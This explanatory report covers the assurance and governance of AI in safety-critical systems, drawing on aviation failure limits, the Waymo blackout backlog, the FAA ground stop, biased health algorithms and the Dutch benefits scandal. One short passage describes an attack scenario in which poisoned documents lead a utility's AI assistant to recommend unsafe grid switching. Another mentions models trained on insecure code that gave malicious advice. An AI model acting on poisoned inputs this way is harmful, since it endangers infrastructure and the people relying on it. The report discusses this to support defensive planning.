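# Governing AI in safety-critical systems: approval before use, human oversight, and how failures spread

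## What makes a system safety-critical, and what AI changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or severe damage to property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway brakes, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors, but also traffic lights and the systems that carry emergency calls. Engineers have spent decades learning to build these systems safely. At the 2022 accident rate, for example, a person who took one jet flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body. AI now does part of the work in some of these systems, but engineers developed the established methods without AI in mind.

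### Hazard, risk and safety function

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if other conditions are present. A microwave oven that keeps running with its door open is in such a state. The other condition is a person standing close to it, since a large dose of microwaves can burn skin or cause cataracts. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so engineers can compare rare reactor meltdowns with frequent car crashes. No system has zero risk. The National Academies count a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level changes over time; for example, the Wright brothers accepted dangers in flight that no airline passenger would accept today.

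A safety function is something a system must do to keep a risk at an accepted level. The oven's safety function is to shut off the microwaves when the door opens. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Microwave Ovens*, every oven must have two independent interlocks that do this, plus a monitor that stops the oven if one or both fail. The interlocks must be independent because a loose connector shared by both would disable both, and the second would add no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once because they share the same software, data or dependency.

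Engineers must decide what each safety function has to do and how reliably it has to do it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, calls the required reliability "safety integrity" and divides it into four levels. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be and how often people are exposed to the hazard (IEC, 2004). The National Academies estimate that traffic lights might need only the lowest level, while the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces need the highest.

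### The worse the failure, the rarer it must be

Aviation has the most explicit version of this trade-off. The scale below comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how aircraft makers can show that their systems are safe.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
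| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The regulation's term for the last row is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the failure to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed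 that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three inputs were rough. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns that the figure is not a target for accident rates. The limit applies to each type of failure separately. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours. Over that time, one type of failure at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, so a hundred types would cause an average of nine catastrophes.

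A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough by itself. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA treats a set of failures as one failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. The calculation also does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can occur.

This method was hard to apply to software long before machine learning arrived. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a mistake in a program has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. Exhaustive testing can find such mistakes in a simple system, but the FAA accepts that a complex one may have too many possible states to test or even list. Makers therefore rely on what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that they have found and corrected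 errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. Engineers often draw the process as a V. One arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the requirements for each part, and the other runs back up through tests of each part, and then of the whole, against those requirements. Much of the confidence in conventional safety-critical software comes from being able to trace each piece of it to a written requirement.

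### What a learned component changes

In September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo began opening its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Other industries are moving more cautiously. In nuclear power, proposed uses include spotting anomalies in inspection data and predicting when parts need maintenance, and many of them leave time for someone to check the output before acting on it. In aviation, the European Union's safety agency, EASA, has drafted guidance covering systems from AI that assists a person to "advanced automation", where the person may be remote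 or absent. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

Most of these systems depend on machine learning. To make a car distinguish pedestrians from lamp posts, developers collect examples rather than write a rule, and a training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit those examples well enough.

The first problem is at the top of the V, with the requirements. The IEC's guide gives an example requirement for a machine with a covered blade: when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within one second. Engineers can check this by measurement. They can't fully check "Identify humans within an image" because nobody can list every image and the right answer to each. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026),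 written for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that if someone could state the correct output for every input, ordinary software could probably do the job. In practice the training data serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designers meant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements are rarely complete and people have to piece them together from regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and experts' unwritten knowledge. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) takes up the engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V altogether because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous.

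Errors are also hard to predict. The National Academies contrast a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the one-in-a-billion failure rates that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since the first rate is per picture and the second is for a whole subsystem, and a car with several sensors has many chances to detect the same pedestrian. The gap is still enormous, and the committee thinks machine learning alone has essentially no chance of closing it. The committee wants designs that can cope with uncertain perception.

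The bigger problem may be that engineers don't know which inputs will cause errors. A model is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, which are hard to recognise with current methods. Similar inputs can also produce very different outputs. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus in ways people could not see, and the network labelled it an ostrich. Engineers can therefore infer little from a passed test about how a model will handle similar cases. Adelard concede that a learned component's failures are systematic in principle, like those of other software, but suggest treating them as random because nobody can work out which inputs will cause them.

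Learned models are also harder to repair than conventional programs. In a conventional program, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and retest whatever they affect. The developer of a learned model has to change the data or the training, which alters the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to handle correctly, so all the testing has to start again. (Adelard mostly assume a model that stops learning before use. To assure one that keeps learning, its makers would have to show that every possible change is safe, which is probably infeasible.) If an operator then sends the new version to a whole fleet, a new error reaches every vehicle at about the same time, so the vehicles do not act as independent safeguards.

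*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that surprising behaviour has long been common in operating systems, databases and other complex software, and that developers have abandoned the habit of writing requirements because they believe machine learning is unique. In one of its examples, which involved no exotic AI failure, faulty scanning data in a popular security tool stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport networks and financial markets. This is a good objection to treating the risks of AI updates as new, since any networked software can spread a fault that fast. The objection is weaker for requirements. Developers can certainly write more of them than they do now, but no one can yet write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian.

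### Who can control what

If nobody can fully assure the learned component by itself, safety depends heavily on the people and equipment around it. Five parties usually share responsibility for a safety-critical AI system, though one company may fill several of these roles.

- The developer chooses the training data, builds and tests the model, and issues updates. It is best placed to know the model's weaknesses but may have little say over where others install it.
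- The integrator builds the model into a car, a scanner or a plant. It can add different kinds of sensors, conventional software that overrides dangerous commands, and a safe fallback. A face-recognition lock, for instance, can lean towards refusing entry when the match is doubtful. An integrator that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it.
- The operator, such as a hospital or a taxi company, decides where and when to use the system, trains the staff, keeps up the maintenance and can take the system out of service.
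- The regulator sets the standard and checks that companies meet it. For microwave ovens, the FDA tests samples in its own laboratory and reviews quality control at the factories.
- The people affected control least. The owner of a faulty oven can unplug it and report it. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi never agreed to the arrangement.

EU law divides most of these duties between a "provider", which develops or markets an AI system, and a "deployer", which uses it.

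Assurance is the work of using evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because daytime driving on dry motorways provides little evidence of how safely a system will drive on a city street in snow. In many industries, the work ends in a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the evidence.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. Adelard point out that supervision works only if the supervisor can tell when to step in and can still bring the system to a safe state. They add that organisations often include a person as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for a machine whose errors may be hard to see. Practice is stricter in aviation, where the FAA expects an aircraft maker to verify, before relying on a pilot's action, that the warning will appear, that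 pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time.

An ethical failure is a decision or omission by responsible people that leaves others exposed to a harm those people knew of or should have looked for. Many accidents do not involve one, since a developer can search properly and still miss a flaw. The failure is ethical if the developer skipped the search, or found the flaw and kept quiet. US law prohibits such silence about microwave ovens, requiring a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect to notify the FDA immediately. The National Academies argue more broadly that machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and that systems have already reached the public without assured safety as a result. The committee connects this with a divide between machine learning and safety engineering, whose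 practitioners use different methods and seldom talk to each other.

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what governance should require. Some want proof that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Others want a person in charge who can override it. A third group would release systems early, watch them closely and correct what goes wrong. A fourth thinks the danger comes mainly from the organisations that build and run the systems, and would start reform there.

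## How one failure spreads into harm for many people

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes or worsens others beyond the place where it began. Most failures do not become cascades, and even a fatal one, such as the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, can end where it happened. Failures reach many people when a maker copies a flaw into every unit of a product, when many units need the same limited help at once, when one infrastructure depends on another, or when an institution overlooks or denies the harm it is doing and carries on. Incidents often combine several of these.

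### A flaw in every copy

The simplest way for one failure to harm many people is through copies of the same system. Strictly speaking, this is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, because the copies fail for the same reason and none has to trigger another.

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give extra appointments and nursing attention to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to score patients and decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely sold product, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

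The developer had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost partly reflects medical need, since sick people generally use more care, but it also depends on whether people can get care and whether they trust the doctors who offer it. Care for Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the model gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic referral, roughly the top 3 percent, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of the group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

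Ordinary accuracy testing would have missed the problem because it compares predicted costs with actual costs, and the developer's mistake was in choosing what to predict. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and race was not among its inputs.

Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates that Obermeyer and colleagues cite. The product's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias, so the problem was not limited to the hospital in the study. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent. New York's insurance and health regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product, and told it to stop using the algorithm or show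 that it did not discriminate. The evidence is strong on who qualified for extra help but weaker on injury, because the study did not measure how many people became sicker for lack of that help.

Using the same tool in many places doesn't necessarily raise the average number of people harmed. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each buy a different tool, and that each tool has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw (invented numbers). On average, ten hospitals will have a flawed tool. If they all buy the same tool, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that no hospital has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. A shared flaw is harder to recover from, since a patient whom one hospital overlooks will probably get the same answer at the next. It may also be harder to notice, because no hospital's results look odd beside the others'. But the maker of a shared product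 can send one correction everywhere, as Waymo tried to do in its recall over cars that passed stopped school buses.

The same reasoning applies to foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that many companies adapt for their own products. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that a minor defect in such a model can spread to every setting where people use it, so that failures in apparently unrelated products are correlated. The paper cites research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice on other subjects. A company that tested only the coding would have missed the malicious advice.

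Two organisations can share a weak point even if they buy different products. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), counts data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels as parts of an AI system's supply chain. A power company and a water company with different AI assistants may rely on the same cloud provider without knowing it.

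### Too many calls for the same help

Driverless taxis in a fleet share a remote assistance team, which gives guidance when a car's software can't determine what to do. A small team can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, many cars in San Francisco needed help at once.

A fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across a wide area. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also send a request for a person to confirm that their plan is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests for confirmation spiked. The company had introduced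 these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages, but this time the staff fell behind.

Cars waiting for an answer stood in junctions and traffic lanes. One resident told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Answering one car's request would not help much if the car in front of it was still waiting.

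The delays then reached the emergency services. A city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A member of the city's Board of Supervisors said that stationary cars had blocked fire engines and city buses, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

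Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders handled at least two of these retrievals.

SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure may count some cars more than once, since Fortune put the San Francisco fleet in the hundreds and The Voice of San Francisco counts almost 1,600 "stoppages". How long each car blocked the road matters more than how many stalled. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars were stopped, what its ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

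An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can build up quickly. A company has 1,500 cars on the road and 40 remote assistants, who each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, or about 25 a minute across the fleet, and the assistants can keep up.

Now a blackout makes each moving car ask once every five minutes. At first the fleet sends 300 requests a minute, far more than the staff can answer, and cars begin to queue. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the flow of requests falls as more cars stop. It levels off when requests arrive exactly as fast as the staff answer them:

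moving cars ÷ 5 minutes = 40 requests per minute, so moving cars = 200

The other 1,300 cars are standing still, and each waits about 33 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give. If requests come at random, about 1,100 cars will stop within the first ten minutes. The table compares some ways the company might respond. It leaves out the extra queues that form when requests bunch together.

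| Invented scenario | Moving | Stopped | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 40 staff | About 1,475 | About 25 | 1 minute |
| Blackout, 40 staff | 200 | 1,300 | 33 minutes |
| Blackout, 80 staff | 400 | 1,100 | 14 minutes |
| Blackout, 40 staff, cars ask half as often | 400 | 1,100 | 28 minutes |
| Blackout, 250 staff | 1,250 | 250 | 1 minute |
| Blackout, 40 staff, only 240 cars in service | 200 | 40 | 1 minute |

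Doubling the staff still leaves about 1,100 cars waiting. To clear the queue, the company would need more than six times its normal staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Taking cars off the road works much better than adding staff. With 40 staff, a fleet of 240 cars keeps as many vehicles moving as a fleet of 1,500, and the other 1,260 only get in the way. A queue starts to build once each car needs help more often than about every 37 minutes, which is only about two-thirds above the normal rate.

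Waymo (2026) reports that in the following February, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 cars, compared with one for 37.5 in the example. The similar ratio is only rough evidence that the real service operates near such a threshold, because that depends just as much on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to answer.

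The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", in which the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's account of a backlog fits both explanations. The company has since told the city that it is adjusting the driving software, training its hotline dispatchers further and creating a system to put urgent problems first.

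### Dependence between infrastructures

In San Francisco, traffic signals needed electricity, the robotaxis worked badly without signals, and the fire service needed the roads that the robotaxis were blocking. These dependencies formed a loop when a robotaxi held up firefighters heading for the substation. Kolt and colleagues describe similar loops between other networks; for example, a power cut can disable internet connections that the power grid itself needs, which causes more power cuts. In networks like these, damage to a few components can cause disproportionate harm.

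Failures spread through infrastructure this way before anyone connected AI to it, and AI apparently played no part in a recent example, the US flight halt of 13 November 2026. L3Harris, which runs the FAA's telecommunications network under contract, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. At about 3:30 that afternoon, instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Equipment on the network was making roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the FAA's ageing systems could handle. The overload interfered with radio contact with aircraft and with radar feeds, as Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) report in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*. The government stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15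 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautions that the halt did not directly cause all of the cancellations.

The FAA first suspected a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a new router, and radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible and that switching one circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse, but the router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had configured the El Dorado router wrongly and monitored the network inadequately, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He also conceded that the FAA's oversight of the contractor had been inadequate. His department has asked its inspector general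 to investigate L3Harris, which says it will cooperate.

Some people suspected AI because the FAA had extended SMART, its new AI-powered planning system, to the whole country only three days earlier. SMART analyses flight schedules, weather forecasts and other data at a single site near Washington, and staff there send recommendations to the FAA's command centre. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that government officials and Air Space Intelligence, the company that designed SMART, said the system had nothing to do with the halt. None of the accounts of the router fault gives reason to doubt them.

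So a routine change, a shared network and slow diagnosis were enough to ground a country's airliners. Roda adds in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones. A backup, like the second interlock on a microwave oven, needs to be independent, because even a few shared causes of failure make it much more likely that both will fail together. Suppose that a main link and its backup are each down on one day in 1,000 (these numbers are also invented). If their failures are independent, both are down on one day in a million. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, they are down together about 50 times as often, or one day in 20,000.

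Roda compares the flight halt with a failure of Microsoft's cloud office services the day before. Microsoft's early explanation was that an upgrade had introduced a fault that had no effect until a later change to the network exposed it. Microsoft says AI agents were not involved. These cases, like the argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* about operating systems and databases, suggest that much of what people fear from AI in infrastructure is a risk of connected software in general. AI could still increase that risk. Roda is concerned that AI tools now produce and apply software changes faster than people can review them, which would create more chances for a routine change to go wrong.

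### Institutions that overlook or deny the harm

The routes above explain how harm spreads in minutes or hours, but harm usually continues for years only when an institution doesn't notice it or won't admit it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of one failure harming many people, although it falls outside the engineering definition of safety-critical because a wrong decision about a benefit does not crash a vehicle or release radiation. Such a decision can still ruin a family, which is why the EU AI Act classifies AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk.

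The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and checked for fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and the country's data protection authority later found this discriminatory. Investigators also treated all parents who used certain childcare agencies as suspects. If an official found that a document was missing or a small contribution was unpaid, the tax authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents whom the tax authority labelled fraudulent or grossly negligent could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

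The score led to a check, the check led to a demand for repayment, and the debt made the parent look like a fraudster. An official or judge could have stopped the error at each stage, but too often they relied on the previous stage. Kolt and colleagues describe a related problem, where a model's predictions influence the data used to train it. If officials investigate one group more often, they will record more mistakes in that group, and a model trained on those records will rate the group as even riskier.

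Officials also had clear warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. In August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same cases. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges had all failed the parents, and the government resigned in January 2021. By then the authorities had harmed tens of thousands of families.

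The model influenced whom officials examined, but harsh repayment rules and a hunt for fraud would have ruined many of these families without any software. This was an ethical failure by the time of Palmen's memo at the latest, because people in charge knew of the harm and left families exposed to it. By contrast, although the developer in the care-management case should have looked for the bias earlier, it checked the result and worked on a correction once researchers had demonstrated the problem.

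San Francisco's transportation and fire chiefs also gave warnings before California regulators approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. They flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis stopping in traffic and worried about what this would mean in an emergency, but the state had the power to decide. Smith describes local officials as some of the best informed and "least empowered" people in the field, and thinks that fire and police departments are in effect subsidising the industry by dealing with its stranded cars. Waymo, unlike the Dutch tax authority, apologised within months and agreed that the city should not have to move its vehicles. But it withheld how long the cars blocked traffic, which made the harm harder for others to assess.

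### What stops a cascade

The quickest way to end the flight halt was to isolate the failing part so that the rest of the network could recover. The FAA's network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the two sites. A router function had started the flooding, so the FAA then switched it off on more than 60 similar routers in case they had the same fault. But L3Harris had to find the source before it could isolate it, and Duffy has criticised the company for taking too long.

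For AI, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the operator limits what a system may do and what it can connect to, requires human approval for some actions and keeps a way to return to the previous version. A company can also release an update to a few vehicles or hospitals first, so that a bad version harms fewer people. These measures reduce some of the convenience that made a shared system attractive. For instance, a bounded assistant is slower, and a staged release makes some users wait longer for an urgent correction.

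Spare capacity can absorb a surge, but the overload example shows how expensive this becomes when every unit needs help at once. Reducing the need for help may be cheaper. Waymo is giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they request help less often at junctions where the traffic lights are out. This seems sensible, but it removes some human checks that Waymo once thought necessary. The update also goes to the whole fleet, so a mistake in it would be a new common-cause failure.

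A safe fallback is a state that a system can enter when it can't continue normally. Air traffic control had a good one when its network failed. Aircraft already in the air landed safely using established procedures, and those on the ground stayed there. The halt stranded travellers and cost a great deal of money, but it preserved the safety margin.

Stopping is a much worse fallback for a robotaxi than for an aircraft at the gate. Hundreds of robotaxis that stop in junctions during a blackout can block a city's ambulances, even though one stopped in a quiet street is only a nuisance. A developer that tests the fallback one car at a time will miss this problem. Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state a vehicle should reach when it can't complete a trip. Smith has argued for four years that the definition should include a minimum standard.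 In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not be classified as a vehicle that can manage on its own. He adds that a blackout could also disable the mobile network, cutting off any car that needs remote advice to get out of the way.

The last defence is to suspend the service early. Koopman thinks Waymo should have done so as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The example of the invented fleet supports his view, since most of the damage happens in the first ten minutes. Kolt and colleagues make the general case by comparing early action to closing a border in an epidemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when the authorities know least about it. Waiting for better information therefore makes the decision easier to justify but less useful.

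Early suspension will sometimes disrupt services unnecessarily, because some alarms will be false. The flight halt shows how severe the disruption can be even when the alarm is real. Suspension also has to be practical. A robotaxi already stuck behind another cannot drive to a depot, and a hospital can switch off a scoring tool only if its staff still know how to choose patients without it. Smith and a colleague had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and blocked roads, and a federal advisory committee recommended similar planning in late 2024. At least two of these conditions occurred together in the blackout a year later.

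### Has AI started a cascade?

There is good evidence that AI can spread harm through copying. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias directly, and the maker confirmed it on a national sample. There is also good evidence that a fleet of AI-driven vehicles can worsen a cascade it did not start, since Waymo and the city agree on the main events of the blackout. In the Netherlands, a model contributed to mass harm, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the law and the officials who applied it.

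There is much less evidence for cascades that begin with an AI error and then spread to other infrastructure, and it consists largely of scenarios. Thapa and colleagues describe an attacker tampering with the documents that an electricity company's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. This strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other automated tools reuse the same bad information and delay the recovery. Each step is believable, but the scenario is an illustration and includes no estimate of how often all the steps would occur together. Kolt and colleagues are similarly cautious, writing that such effects "could—and perhaps already do—arise" in AI.

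*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces possible paths from a local failure to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. It calls for separate evidence that the first failure would happen, that it would spread, and that people could not stop it or recover. The same standard is useful for smaller disasters. The San Francisco blackout is evidence that robotaxis can obstruct an emergency service for part of a day, but it does not establish that they would cause mass casualties in an earthquake. Koopman is still right that a city should plan for one.

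AI has not clearly started a cascade of failures, but this is only modestly reassuring because operators have so far given AI little direct authority over the most tightly connected systems. SMART's recommendations, for example, pass through two sets of people before they reach an air traffic controller. Even a long, faultless record in that role would be weak evidence that a system could safely reroute aircraft by itself.

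## The case for proof of safety before use

Supporters of this approach argue that before a company uses a potentially dangerous system on a public road or in a hospital, it should have to show that the system is safe enough there. If it can't, it should not use the system, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. They place the burden of proof on the company because it knows more about the system than pedestrians or patients do and, unlike them, expects to profit from it. The rule matters most when there is little evidence about a system's safety. If critics had to prove danger, a poorly understood system would stay in use until it hurt someone.

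A National Academies committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a machine learning system is sufficiently safe before its broad use, rather than leaving safety to be investigated after accidents. Limiting the requirement to broad use leaves room for small, supervised trials, without which manufacturers could not collect much of the evidence. The committee also recommends reviews like those of the institutional review boards that oversee research on human subjects in the United States, which review a plan before an experiment begins and again as the work changes.

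Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that confidence in a critical system should rest only on parts that engineers understand almost completely. The supporting argument must have no gaps and must be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change its conclusion. The maker must also show that any remaining doubts pose negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby do not think learned components can meet this standard in most current applications.

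They still see a place for AI, provided that safety doesn't depend on it. They propose surrounding the learned component with "guards", simpler systems that check its behaviour and override it when necessary. For example, an AI system can steer a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks that the drone stays inside its permitted airspace and takes over if it leaves. Engineers can verify the navigation system by established methods, so they don't have to trust the AI to keep the drone inside. When a maker cannot make a convincing case for safety, the answer may be to redesign the system or use it in an easier setting.

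### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

A safety case starts with one broad claim about a system. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) explains that engineers break this claim into narrower ones until each rests directly on evidence. A safety case needs more than good test results. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls for a separate argument that explains how each document helps show that no unreasonable risk remains.

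Imagine that a town wants to run a small electric shuttle around a one-kilometre loop of public streets. AI software recognises other road users, the top speed is 15 km/h, and an attendant rides on board. The shuttle runs only in daylight and dry weather. The maker and the operator might put forward this top claim:

*On this route and in these conditions, the shuttle is less likely to injure someone than a minibus with a human driver.*

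The table breaks the claim into five parts. The shuttle is invented, but two of the doubts come from incidents with real ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle runs only on its mapped route, in daylight and dry weather | Tests in which it refuses to start, or stops safely, outside these conditions | The rain detector may be a learned component that makes mistakes of its own |
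| It can stop for a pedestrian who steps out between parked vehicles | A calculated stopping distance, confirmed on a test track | The software may recognise the pedestrian too late |
| A sudden stop does not injure passengers | Braking tests with people or dummies in the seats | Some passengers may not be wearing belts or holding on |
| If stopping is not enough, the attendant can move the shuttle out of danger | Timed drills and training records | The controls may be out of reach |
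| A software update does not undo any of this | A full retest of each version before release | Retraining may change behaviour that the tests do not cover |

The maker must also argue that the list of hazards is complete. A case with five well-supported parts would still fail if nobody had considered a battery fire, or a blackout that left the shuttle blocking an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even the best methods for finding hazards are imperfect and depend on the skill of the people using them.

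*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a scene like the one in the second row, with a pedestrian about to step out between parked vehicles. The hazard is a vehicle that follows its lane too fast to brake in time. A simple calculation can turn this into a speed limit:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose parked cars hide the pedestrian until the shuttle is 3 metres away, the software takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second every second. At 15 km/h the shuttle needs 5 metres to stop, which is too far. At 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h, it needs exactly 3 metres. The maker therefore sets a limit of 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, which reduces the stopping distance to 2.7 metres.

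A reviewer could now question the half-second figure. If the software sometimes takes a full second to recognise a pedestrian, the stopping distance at 10 km/h rises to 4.1 metres and the shuttle hits the person. So the maker needs evidence about the slowest reaction it can expect on this route, not just the average. Such evidence is hard to get for a learned component because its errors are difficult to predict.

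The maker could add a guard, such as a laser sensor with simple software that brakes for any object in the shuttle's path without trying to identify it. Engineers could verify its reaction time much more easily. But the guard would also brake hard for an empty cardboard box, and more false alarms like this would make the claim about passengers harder to support because they would cause more sudden stops.

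A maker that assumed stopping was always safe would miss the risk that a sudden stop could injure passengers. In February 2020 an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, pulled away from a stop and then braked sharply at 7.1 miles per hour (about 11 km/h). A 44-year-old woman fell from her seat and was injured. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reports that an internal safety mechanism had triggered the brakes, and that the company called this "the safest response". The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, suspended passenger service on 16 of the company's shuttles. The conditions for resuming service included seat belts, warnings about sudden stops, and training for staff to remind passengers to hold on.

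If the maker can't settle the doubts about pedestrians, it can change the plan. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a shuttle on a dedicated track or rails, where it would not need sophisticated AI to interpret traffic. The safety case would be much easier to make, but the town would have to build the track and the shuttle could no longer use ordinary streets.
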